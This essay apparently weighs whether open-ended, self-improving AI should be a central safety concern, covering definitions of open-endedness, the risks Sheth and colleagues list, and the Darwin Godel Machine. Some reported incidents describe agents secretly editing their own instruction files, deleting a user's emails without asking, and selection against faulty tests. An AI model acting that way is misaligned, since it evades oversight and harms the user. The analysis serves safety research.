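# Should open-ended growth in complexity be a central concern in AI safety?

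## What do open-endedness, complexity and emergence mean?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human technology is another. Artificial-life researchers made "open-endedness" a technical term, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the phrase "open-ended learning".

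Some AI systems, and some populations of systems, may be open-ended, meaning that they keep producing new behaviour with no fixed goal or end point. Some researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) regard this as a distinct danger that needs its own research. Others think it is already covered by established work on alignment (the match between what an AI system does and what its designers or users intend), human oversight and systems that improve themselves. The dispute is partly about words, because "open-ended", "complex" and "emergent" each have several meanings, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

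### Evolution and artificial life

Life on Earth probably began with something like a single bacterial cell, and over several billion years its descendants came to include plants, birds and human beings. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare this history to a single run of an algorithm that has never finished. By contrast, programs that imitate evolution to solve engineering problems run for a few days, then converge on a solution or get stuck. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry, have tried for decades to find out what these programs lack.

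Tierra is a well-known early attempt. Ray (1991) described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* as a world of short computer programs that share a memory of 60,000 instructions, the "soup", and take turns on a processor. Ray wrote only one of these programs, an ancestor of 80 instructions that measures its own length and copies itself into free memory. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts to delete programs, mostly those that are old or have produced many errors.

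The ancestor's descendants filled the soup within about 400,000 executed instructions, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million. A single flipped bit can produce a parasite by turning the marker in front of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then computes its length as 45 and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying routine. Programs in Tierra may execute one another's code, so the offspring reproduce by running a neighbour's routine. Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, some parasites evolved ways round it, and "hyper-parasites" appeared that captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Ray had not designed any of these behaviours. He ran everything inside a simulated computer, partly because he worried that evolving machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to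 eradicate.

Natural selection of this kind needs nothing specific to biology, such as genes, and it needs no intentions or goals. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences, and the variants leave different numbers of offspring. In Tierra, copying errors create the differences, self-copying passes them on, and competition for memory and processor time determines how many copies each variant leaves.

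They do not guarantee endless invention either. Evolutionary algorithms satisfy all three, but Stanley and colleagues report that even the most sophisticated ones soon stop producing anything new. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended an artificial world is. A world called Geb later passed the highest grade of this test, but people who watched it saw creatures learning to chase each other and little else of interest. It is unclear whether the world or the test was deficient. Open-endedness also may not require selection, since a single human brain seems capable of open-ended creativity without a population of competing variants.

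### Novelty and learnability

AI researchers in this debate now most readily cite a definition from Google DeepMind. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended for a given observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a program, design, behaviour or new agent (an AI system that takes a sequence of actions to carry out a task). The observer may be a person or another program, and must be able to make predictions.

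Let the observer watch the artifacts up to time $t$, stop, and then predict the artifact that will appear at some later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for its average over chance. The system shows novelty when

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still later one will be harder to predict. Not every artifact has to be more surprising than the one before it. The system is learnable when

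$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who has watched for longer always predicts a given artifact better.

Suppose, for example, that the error equals the number of steps since the observer stopped watching, $\ell(t,T)=T-t$. An observer who stopped at step 10 has an error of 40 on artifact 50 and of 50 on artifact 60. The error grows for later artifacts, so there is novelty. An observer who stopped at step 30 has an error of 20 on artifact 50. Watching for 20 more steps halves the error, so there is learnability too.

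Random noise is not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows static, and throws of a fair die work the same way. However long the observer has watched, the expected error is the same for every future throw, so later throws are no harder to predict than the next one. A repeating sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 is not open-ended either. Once the observer has learned the pattern, the error stays at zero, so later numbers are no harder to predict and more watching cannot help. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, what it shows is novel but not learnable, because old channels give no information about the next one.

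Whether a system is open-ended depends partly on the observer. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vastly better aeronautics would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student could find them both new and instructive. The observer also chooses how to measure prediction error, which lets the definition account for what the observer finds interesting. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers will try to predict the methods and ignore the font. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on automatically selected tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month.

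Observers are also limited by memory. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and an article on the chain rule becomes harder again once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is. So a system can stop being open-ended for people while still producing things that a more capable observer could learn from. The safety argument that others have built on the definition starts from this possibility.

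The learnability condition is very strict, since a single extra observation that fails to improve the observer's predictions breaks it. Hughes and colleagues concede this and suggest a weaker version, in which more observations should only rarely make a prediction worse. Nobody could verify either version over an infinite future. In practice, a claim that a system is open-ended is hard to test unless it specifies an observer, an error measure and a period of time.

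### Where complexity comes in

Neither formula measures complexity growth, which is an increase over time in the structure of what a process produces. Suppose a counter starts at zero, goes up by one on heads and down by one on tails, and the observer measures error as the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The best forecast of any later position is the last position seen, and its expected squared error equals the number of tosses since then, as in the invented case above. The counter therefore satisfies both conditions forever, although its mechanism never becomes more complex than a coin toss.

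Hughes and colleagues connect open-endedness to complexity in an appendix, where they restate their definition in terms of compression. In this version, novelty means that the observer, using everything learned so far, needs ever longer descriptions to record later artifacts, which they describe as growing complexity "according to the observer". They conjecture, without proof, that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. But complexity in this sense still depends on what the observer cannot yet predict, and the description of the counter's position also gets longer on average.

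Measures that don't depend on an observer also have problems. The best known in computer science is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits have about the highest complexity possible because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The measure therefore rates static as more complex than a symphony. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, either. File-compression software gives only an upper bound, because it may miss structure that a better method would find.

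Biologists and engineers often measure complexity by counting parts instead, such as cell types, components or lines of code. A weakness of this method is that the result can depend on where one counts. In Tierra, whether complexity grew depends on whether one counts within a program or across the community. The parasite has 45 instructions and the ancestor 80, so by length the programs became simpler, while the web of hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites became more elaborate.

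Neither complexity nor open-endedness implies the other. A jet engine, for example, is very complex but never produces anything new. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) similarly distinguishes closed systems, which can be complex, from open-ended ones, which also leave room for true novelty and surprise.

### Rival definitions

As of December 2025, researchers had not fully agreed on how to define open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Some doubt that measuring it is the right aim and would rather study the mechanisms that produce it. Hughes and colleagues disagree and think that specifying the observer makes measurement possible.

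Researchers in the evolutionary tradition study the conditions under which a population will keep producing new forms. Some also require the forms to become more complex. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce; the evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion; individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world; and the way the system encodes individuals must not limit how complex they can become. Because these conditions describe a mechanism, an engineer can check a design against them before running it, which the definition by novelty and learnability does not allow. They apply only to things that reproduce, though, so they would not cover a single model that set itself new tasks.

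A search-based definition treats open-endedness as the exploration of a very large space without a target, and does not require reproduction. The main example is novelty search, an algorithm by Stanley and Lehman. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a walking robot keeps the candidates that walk furthest, whereas novelty search keeps those that move differently from anything found before, even if they get nowhere. In a simulator, novelty search started with two-legged robots that could not walk and produced ones that could. Stanley and colleagues report that these robots walked significantly better on average than those bred directly for walking. Their explanation is that useful intermediate steps often do not resemble the goal, so a program that rewards only progress towards the goal discards them. The search-based definition describes how a system works but provides no test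 for when a given run has stopped being open-ended.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit the search view to Sigaud and colleagues, whose definition requires much less. It says that an observer considers a process open-ended if, at every point in time, the process will later produce something new to that observer. Sigaud and colleagues derive from this that the number of distinct products has no upper bound, which excludes any process that cycles through a finite set. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on without end still qualifies if the observer counts each number as new, whereas under the DeepMind definition it stops qualifying once the observer has grasped the rule. Sigaud and colleagues deliberately accept such trivial cases because they want to isolate one elementary property and add others, such as a growing repertoire of skills, separately.

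The most direct challenge to the DeepMind definition concerns ability. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can generate new and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything, which is just what the coin-driven counter does. They propose to ask how much an agent has to know in order to do as well as it does. Their setting is the "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and $A$ for the chosen action, the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward $\rho$ is

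$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of the action and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the choice of action reveals about the environment. $B_\rho$ is thus the least information with which an agent could earn $\rho$ on average. An environment counts as open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

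Most familiar problems fail this test. With ten slot machines, naming the best one takes at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and more information than that is never useful, however long the agent plays. With infinitely many unrelated machines, the amount of useful information grows at most logarithmically. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes. The agent faces an endless row of switches and may turn on any finite number of them in each round. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so an unexamined switch lowers the reward on average, and only about 16% are worth turning on. There are always more good switches to find, and the agent has to learn about each one. An environment can pass without unlimited rewards, since a variant with rewards of only 0 or 1 also passes.

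This fills a gap that matters for safety, because harm depends on what a system can do and hardly at all on how surprising it is. But the approach is less general. Zhu and Van Roy prove their results for bandits, which are very different from an agent that writes software, and their definition describes environments, while Hughes and colleagues' describes systems. The definition by novelty and learnability is still more useful here, because it applies to any sequence of artifacts and gives a human observer the position an overseer would have. However, evidence that a system meets that definition is not enough to show that its capability or complexity is rising.

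### Three uses of "emergence"

Emergence means that a system behaves in ways that its parts do not on their own, or that nobody foresaw from smaller versions of it. AI researchers use the word in at least three different senses.

Emergence, in its oldest sense, refers to collective behaviour. Tierra's parasitism is an example, since a 45-instruction program does nothing of interest alone in memory and becomes a parasite only next to a host. Sheth and colleagues have this sense in mind when they warn that individually aligned components may interact in ways that are harmful overall.

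The phrase "emergent abilities" uses "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that small models lack and a larger model in the same series has. These abilities do not involve interaction between agents. They are surprising because extrapolating from the small models fails to predict them, and that failure may depend on how the evaluator scores the task.

The word also covers unexpected generalisation after training. This happens when a developer trains a finished model further on narrow material and its behaviour changes in areas the material did not cover. For example, a model trained on insecure code might begin to give malicious advice about other subjects, although neither the size of the model nor the number of agents has changed. The three phenomena need different tests, and demonstrating one does little to establish the others.

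Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence, and this distinction is independent of the ones above. Behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but nobody can in practice work it out without running the system or a simulation of it. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow from them even in principle; consciousness is the usual candidate. The parasites in Tierra are a clear example of weak emergence. Anyone with the instruction set, the starting state and the sequence of random mutations could reproduce every parasite step by step, but Ray still had to run the program to find out that parasites would appear. The concern about open-ended AI requires only weak emergence, which means in practice that inspecting the parts beforehand may not reveal what the whole will do.

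### What "central concern" could mean

Calling open-ended growth a central concern in AI safety might mean that it deserves a large share of the field's money and researchers relative to other problems. A real danger can still deserve little funding if the work is intractable or if research on other topics would solve it anyway.

It might instead be a claim about permission, namely that nobody should deploy an open-ended system until its developers have dealt with its particular risks. Sheth and colleagues argue for this, but their wording leaves the strength of the demand unclear. Their title sets the limit at deployment, but in the text they say developers must address the risks "before further development", which is far stricter. The scope of the demand matters as much as its strength. They adopt the DeepMind definition but apply their concern to a continuum that includes language-model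 agents with lasting memory, so a condition on deployment could cover many ordinary products that nobody has shown to be open-ended. Such a rule might be justified even if the research it required needed few resources.

On the most ambitious reading, open-endedness is the framework for all of AI safety. Alignment, oversight and control of self-improving systems would then be parts of the single problem of steering a process whose products nobody can list in advance. This framework would be worth adopting only if it led researchers to predictions or safeguards that they would not have reached with the existing categories.

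## Why might a system that keeps producing new things be hard to keep safe?

Testing an AI system before release shows how it behaves at that moment. If the system later produces things nobody has seen, the test results may not hold for them. This problem is the starting point of what one might call the argument from novelty, which holds that the continual invention that makes a system open-ended also makes it hard to control. Researchers have developed the argument in three main papers, from 2020, 2024 and 2026.

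### Creativity against control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts open-ended search with "directed search". In directed search, an engineer writes down an objective, such as accuracy at classifying images, and a program adjusts itself to meet it. In open-ended search, the engineer only sets conditions, such as which programs may reproduce, and hopes that some of the many products will be useful. The paper compares this role to regulating an economy or handing out research funds.

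Because the engineer's influence is indirect, three sets of goals can differ. The "ideal objective" is what the engineer wants, including safety. The "explicit incentives" are what the algorithm rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have "agent incentives", which are whatever they pursue. Suppose someone had run biological evolution to obtain beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, and humans mostly pursue neither directly. They feel hunger and sexual desire, which led their ancestors to do both. Once conditions changed, these drives no longer served the same end. People now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

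Directed search can go wrong in the same way, but its explicit incentive nearly always translates the aim directly. Open-ended search leaves more room for error because its incentive is a guess about what will stimulate invention.

Ecoffet and colleagues also think that some of this divergence is good. Much of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, exists because humans pursue ends other than reproduction. An engineer who tied every agent tightly to the incentives of the search might lose what made the search worthwhile. This concern conflicts with the usual aim of alignment. But humans are judging ends that they arrived at themselves, and their approval is no reason to expect that the engineers of an artificial search would approve of the ends their agents arrived at.

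Hughes and colleagues, who define open-endedness by novelty and learnability, look for dangers at each stage as knowledge passes between people and AI. An open-ended system might invent something with harmful uses, and the danger is greater if it can act on its inventions at once. People may struggle to steer it because it often has no well-defined objective for them to edit. Governments may have to adapt their rules after a new technology appears, and if they wait too long, the technology may be too entrenched to remove. Components that are each safe may also cause trouble in combination.

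They also argue that overseers can no longer give informed guidance once a system's artifacts are too complex for people to learn from, so a developer who wants the system to stay open-ended for humans already has a reason to keep it understandable. This is true, but it only helps if the developer wants that. A company whose system designs effective drugs may be content not to understand the designs. The system would then no longer count as open-ended for its human observers, but it would be just as dangerous.

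### Seven risks

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, by Sheth and colleagues, makes the fullest case that such systems are hard to keep safe. It lists seven risks, beginning with unpredictability. If a system makes scientific discoveries, for example, nobody can tell at the outset whether a later discovery will help someone build a biological weapon. An agent trained to maximise a fixed reward is easier to predict, because we can at least expect it to favour actions that earn the reward.

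Their second risk is weak guidance. A system without a fixed objective is hard to steer towards valuable or safe results, and a constraint that suits an early version may not suit a later one. The third is drifting alignment. Designers can build their values into an open-ended system only through the way they set up the process, and the system's goals may change as it runs. Sheth and colleagues illustrate this with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as an agent for its user. One OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

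A user told another OpenClaw agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program compressed the history and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Sheth and colleagues offer this as an example of unpredictability, but it is weak evidence about open-endedness. Deleting emails is not a new kind of behaviour, and the failure would have been just as serious in an agent that never invented anything. The case does show that agents can lose safety instructions during long tasks. Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, and they describe such incidents as precursors.

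The fourth risk is poor traceability. Small early differences between two runs can grow until the runs end very differently, so it is hard to work out which event led to a given result. Some oversight methods rely on changing one thing and comparing the outcomes, and they become less informative when every change has many knock-on effects. Closed worlds such as Tierra are an exception because their runs can be repeated exactly. An agent that deals with people and live websites is harder to trace because nobody can replay what those people and websites did.

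The fifth risk is wasted resources. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to search for better algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing objects into bins. Such waste is a reason to budget carefully, but it is not dangerous in the way the other risks are.

The sixth category is social harm. New artifacts may arrive faster than institutions can respond, and many may be misleading or trivial. People's values may gradually adapt to what machines produce, and it may be unclear who is responsible for results that nobody designed. Ordinary AI systems raise most of these problems too. Sheth and colleagues plausibly argue that continual novelty makes them worse, but they do not measure how much worse. Their last risk is a claimed trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, which needs separate treatment because it is a claim about what is possible.

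### A safety certificate that expires

To make the problem of changing behaviour precise, Sheth and colleagues give a formula. Let $A_{t'}$ be the artifact that appears at time $t'$, $h(A_{t'})$ the harm it does, and $M_t$ everything that an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk is the expected harm,

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t],$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails when

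$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

The estimated harm can be below the threshold for one artifact and above it for a later one, so a developer who has approved the first cannot assume that the second is safe.

The formula does not quite capture the worry, because the same observer judges both artifacts at the same time $t$. Suppose that the threshold is 1 and that in January an engineer expects a harm of 0.2 from February's artifact and 3 from June's. The formula counts this as a failure, but the engineer has been warned and can stop the system in May. It would be worse if January's estimate for June were also 0.2 and the engineer discovered the true danger only in June. That case requires two observers, or one observer at two times:

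$$R_t(A_{t^*})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

Neither version requires novelty. A factory that publishes a plan to make soap in February and explosives in June can satisfy the original formula, even though the switch surprises nobody. So the formula describes a way safety approval can fail, but we need a further argument to show that open-ended systems are especially prone to it.

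### From novelty to danger

The main difficulty with that argument is that the novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning, while real overseers can keep watching. Sheth and colleagues use the condition to show that later artifacts are always harder to predict from a given starting point. One step of their derivation is also not strictly valid, because they assume that a higher average error implies a lower average probability for what actually happens. For example, if one observer always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, and another gives it 0.99 in 60% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, the second has both a higher average logarithmic error (1.85 against 0.69) and a higher average probability (0.60 against 0.50). This flaw matters little, since the error is itself a reasonable measure of unpredictability.

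An overseer can fall further and further behind a system even when it is learnable, meaning that the longer they watch, the better they predict any given artifact. With the coin-driven counter, someone who watches until just before each toss always has an expected squared error of 1, however long the process runs. If the tenth toss instead moves the counter ten places, the hundredth a hundred, and so on, the counter is still novel and learnable, but the error keeps growing. It is 100 just before the tenth toss and 10,000 just before the hundredth.

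The argument therefore works only if overseers learn more slowly than the system changes. This may well be true of some AI systems. A program can produce thousands of designs in the time an engineer takes to study one. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that neuroscientists still have not worked out how the brain functions, though evolution produced it long ago. But someone would have to measure whether it is true of a particular system and its overseers.

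Overseers may also learn to predict the size and cost of a system's designs but still be unable to tell which ones will fail dangerously. A long record of strong performance doesn't show that the system has explored every weakness, either. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, which copies of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, play better than any human. Researchers who deliberately searched for ways to beat these copies still found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Watching AlphaZero improve would not have reliably revealed these strategies.

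A system can become harder to predict without becoming more harmful. A program that designs ever more surprising wallpaper, for example, could meet the conditions of novelty and learnability indefinitely without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept this point for alignment, writing that their claim is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone" because it also depends on a notion of human values.

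A system that keeps producing new artifacts may be hard to keep safe because each one could have some chance of being seriously harmful. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 each time and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one seriously harmful artifact in 1,000 is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the run continues. Risk need not build up this way if the chance falls quickly. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with every artifact, the total risk would always stay below 1 in 500. A fixed model that answers millions of questions also accumulates risk, but novelty adds the difficulty that past artifacts may be a poor guide to the chance that the next one is harmful.

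The argument is strongest when some harms cannot be undone. If every mistake were reversible, overseers could let the system surprise them, observe the damage and correct it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains a theorem about agents for which this is impossible. These agents are "asymptotically optimal", which roughly means that in the long run they do as well as possible in whatever environment they face. Such an agent cannot rule out that some untried course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything. Every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so an agent that is never destroyed must at some point have lost the ability to cause its own destruction. The paper calls such an agent "incapacitated".

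The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a situation where it is sure of near-maximal reward forever, since it could then stop exploring. The conclusion holds for all existing designs of this kind even without that assumption. The theorem applies only partly to open-ended AI. An open-ended system need not try everything, as the wallpaper program shows, and many systems explore inside simulations, where destruction does little harm. The result is most relevant to a system that explores without limit and acts directly on the world. Such a system would be dangerous even if its overseers learned quickly, because they could learn about a fatal action only after the system had taken it.

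### Do speed, novelty and safety have to compete?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma among speed (how quickly new artifacts appear), novelty (how original they are), and safety (whether the system respects constraints and avoids harm). In their view, improving any two of these "necessarily degrades the third". They call the conflict structural and add that the right balance depends on the application. A system that makes art can be allowed more freedom than one that designs drugs.

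The proposed trade-off between producing new things and staying safe has no derivation behind it, and OpenClaw is the only example given. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a public registry of more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures fit the idea that growth outpaced security, but they do not establish a trade-off, because there is no slower or less inventive registry for comparison and the number of vulnerabilities does not measure how original the skills were. Better security checks might have removed many of the vulnerabilities without slowing anything down.

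A narrower version of the claim does follow if review capacity is fixed. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to check artifacts. If each takes half an hour, the team can check 80 a week. If the artifacts become more original and each takes four hours, it can check only ten, so the developer must slow down, accept less originality or release some unchecked. More reviewers or better tools would relax this limit, and a badly designed system might improve in speed, originality and safety at once. Sheth and colleagues have identified a likely practical conflict but have not shown that it is unavoidable.

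*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports a different trilemma, based on a theoretical argument and experiments. It claims that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving by itself, remain completely isolated and preserve its original level of safety all at once. It argues that a closed system gradually loses information about human safety requirements. A system with no outside input cannot gain such information, but it need not lose any if it keeps an exact copy of the rules and continues to apply it. Even if the result is right, it does not support the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, because it applies only to isolated systems. The agents could in principle go on changing safely as long as people kept correcting them.

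### Cooperation, robustness and the limits of control

Some researchers expect open-ended systems to become safer by themselves, because interacting agents may learn that cooperation benefits them. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings may not carry over to long-running systems with weak constraints, and that groups can also amplify failures. Their objection is sound, since even agents that coordinate well may do so in ways that harm outsiders. But it shows only that cooperation is not guaranteed, not how often it would arise.

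A more substantial objection is that open-ended search could make AI safer by preparing it for the unexpected. Joel Lehman, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on creativity and control, makes this case with Meyerson and other colleagues in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025). They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risks, which can be assigned probabilities, and uncertainties, which cannot. They argue that machine learning handles risks well and largely ignores uncertainties. In its usual strategy, "anticipate-and-train", developers collect as many situations as they can think of, train a single model on them, and hope that it copes with the rest. They then often deploy many copies of the model, which may all fail together. For example, hundreds of self-driving cars with the same software could break down on the same day in rare weather.

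Evolution works by what Lehman and colleagues call "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of surviving, each a bet on an unknown future, and those that fail disappear. Lehman and colleagues think this explains why organisms can do well in places they did not evolve for. Zebra mussels, for instance, travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. For AI safety, Lehman and colleagues recommend that developers aim for systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them, instead of trying to foresee every change in circumstances.

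They acknowledge that the evidence for this is still thin. Open-ended methods have helped agents generalise in particular tasks, but not when the new situation differed in kind. They also know of no test of whether artificial-life worlds produce this sort of robustness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) claims more confidently that agents trained on an unending variety of challenges cope better with unseen tasks and new agents.

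Robustness can also help a system while harming others. The mussels flourished, but they displaced native species and clogged water pipes. An agent that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous if it can survive every change in its surroundings. Evolution also filters out bad bets by letting them fail, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when the failure is a catastrophe. The same problem affects a proposal by Hughes and colleagues to make safety "anti-fragile", so that it grows stronger with each new danger it meets, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

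Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can improve robustness, but argue that they can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Both claims can be true because they mostly concern different uses. A developer can use open-ended search to generate varied training tasks or hostile test questions, then release a model that no longer changes. The argument from novelty applies mainly to systems that keep inventing after release. It gives little reason to avoid open-ended search in training or testing, as long as the search itself is contained.

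The most pessimistic objection is that nobody can constrain an open-ended system, so attempts will either fail or destroy what makes it useful. Sheth and colleagues respond that they do not want to restrict development broadly, and that early analysis can preserve the benefits while preventing overregulation later. This addresses the worry about losing usefulness, but not the claim that such systems can't be constrained. If no constraint works, requiring safety before deployment would mean never deploying these systems where they could do serious harm.

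Others doubt that safety can come first. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together, since the solutions may depend on how the system is built. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) discusses systems that extend their own standards of evaluation. It calls for work on capability and safety "together, not in sequence", because the mechanism that makes such a system open-ended also makes it hard to constrain. Even *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the institute of one of Sheth's co-authors, asks for safety research to advance "alongside capabilities". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because developers could study safety while they build a system and still refuse to release it until the safety work is done.

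It is uncertain whether open-ended systems can be controlled, and biology offers examples of both success and failure. Ecoffet and colleagues note that people turned wolves into dogs and bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production resulted in "killer bees", and the cane toads people released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. One likely reason for the difference is that breeders choose which animals reproduce in every generation, and nobody could do that for the toads once they were loose.

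Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments. Researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. If the copies ended up broadly alike, developers could forecast the kind of thing a system would produce, if not the details. A second experiment would test whether a search can find good designs in wanted categories without ever producing good ones in forbidden categories. Success would show that, at least in that setting, a search can remain inventive while avoiding specified dangers, but the forbidden categories could cover only dangers that someone had already thought of.

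## Do self-improving AI systems keep growing, and do they stay safe?

The argument from novelty applies to systems that keep inventing, but evolution in artificial worlds typically produces a burst of new forms and then levels off. Researchers offer several explanations. Simple worlds may not meet Soros and Stanley's condition that new individuals open up new ways to survive. A population can also get stuck on a "local optimum", a design that every small change makes worse, especially if the program keeps only the current best. In addition, the procedure that generates variants usually stays the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes this criticism of several programs that use language models to invent code or skills. Their agents cannot rewrite the machinery that improves them, which limits what they can explore.

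Some newer systems address the last two problems by keeping old versions of an agent in case they turn out to be useful, and by letting the agent rewrite its own code, including the code it will use for the next rewrite.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The main example is the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

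The system breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and some surrounding code that gives the model its tools, instructions and working procedure. The model itself stays frozen, and only the surrounding code changes. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It starts as the only member of an archive, and then the system repeats four steps:

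1. The program picks a parent from the archive. High scores improve an agent's chances, and so does having few working offspring. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding problems. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

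Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents became able to view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have another model choose the best.

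Self-modification and the archive both contributed. When the original agent did all the rewriting, gains soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvement harder. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A program that built only on the best agent so far would have abandoned their line of descent.

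The Polyglot figures also show that the score used to guide a search tends to overstate the improvement. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. Roughly a third of the apparent gain disappeared, probably because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance. The rest of the gain looks real, because the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its search, and it also beat the first agent when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different language model.

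SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version that Zhang and colleagues used. Of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Memorised answers alone cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because the same frozen model powered the first agent and the last, but better tools may have helped the model use what it remembered. Faulty tests are a greater worry for a system that evolves against them, because the loop selects agents for passing the tests, even when the tests are wrong.

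People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents. The agents can't change any of these. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work a version that edits its own search procedure or retrains its own language model.

### Agents that share discoveries

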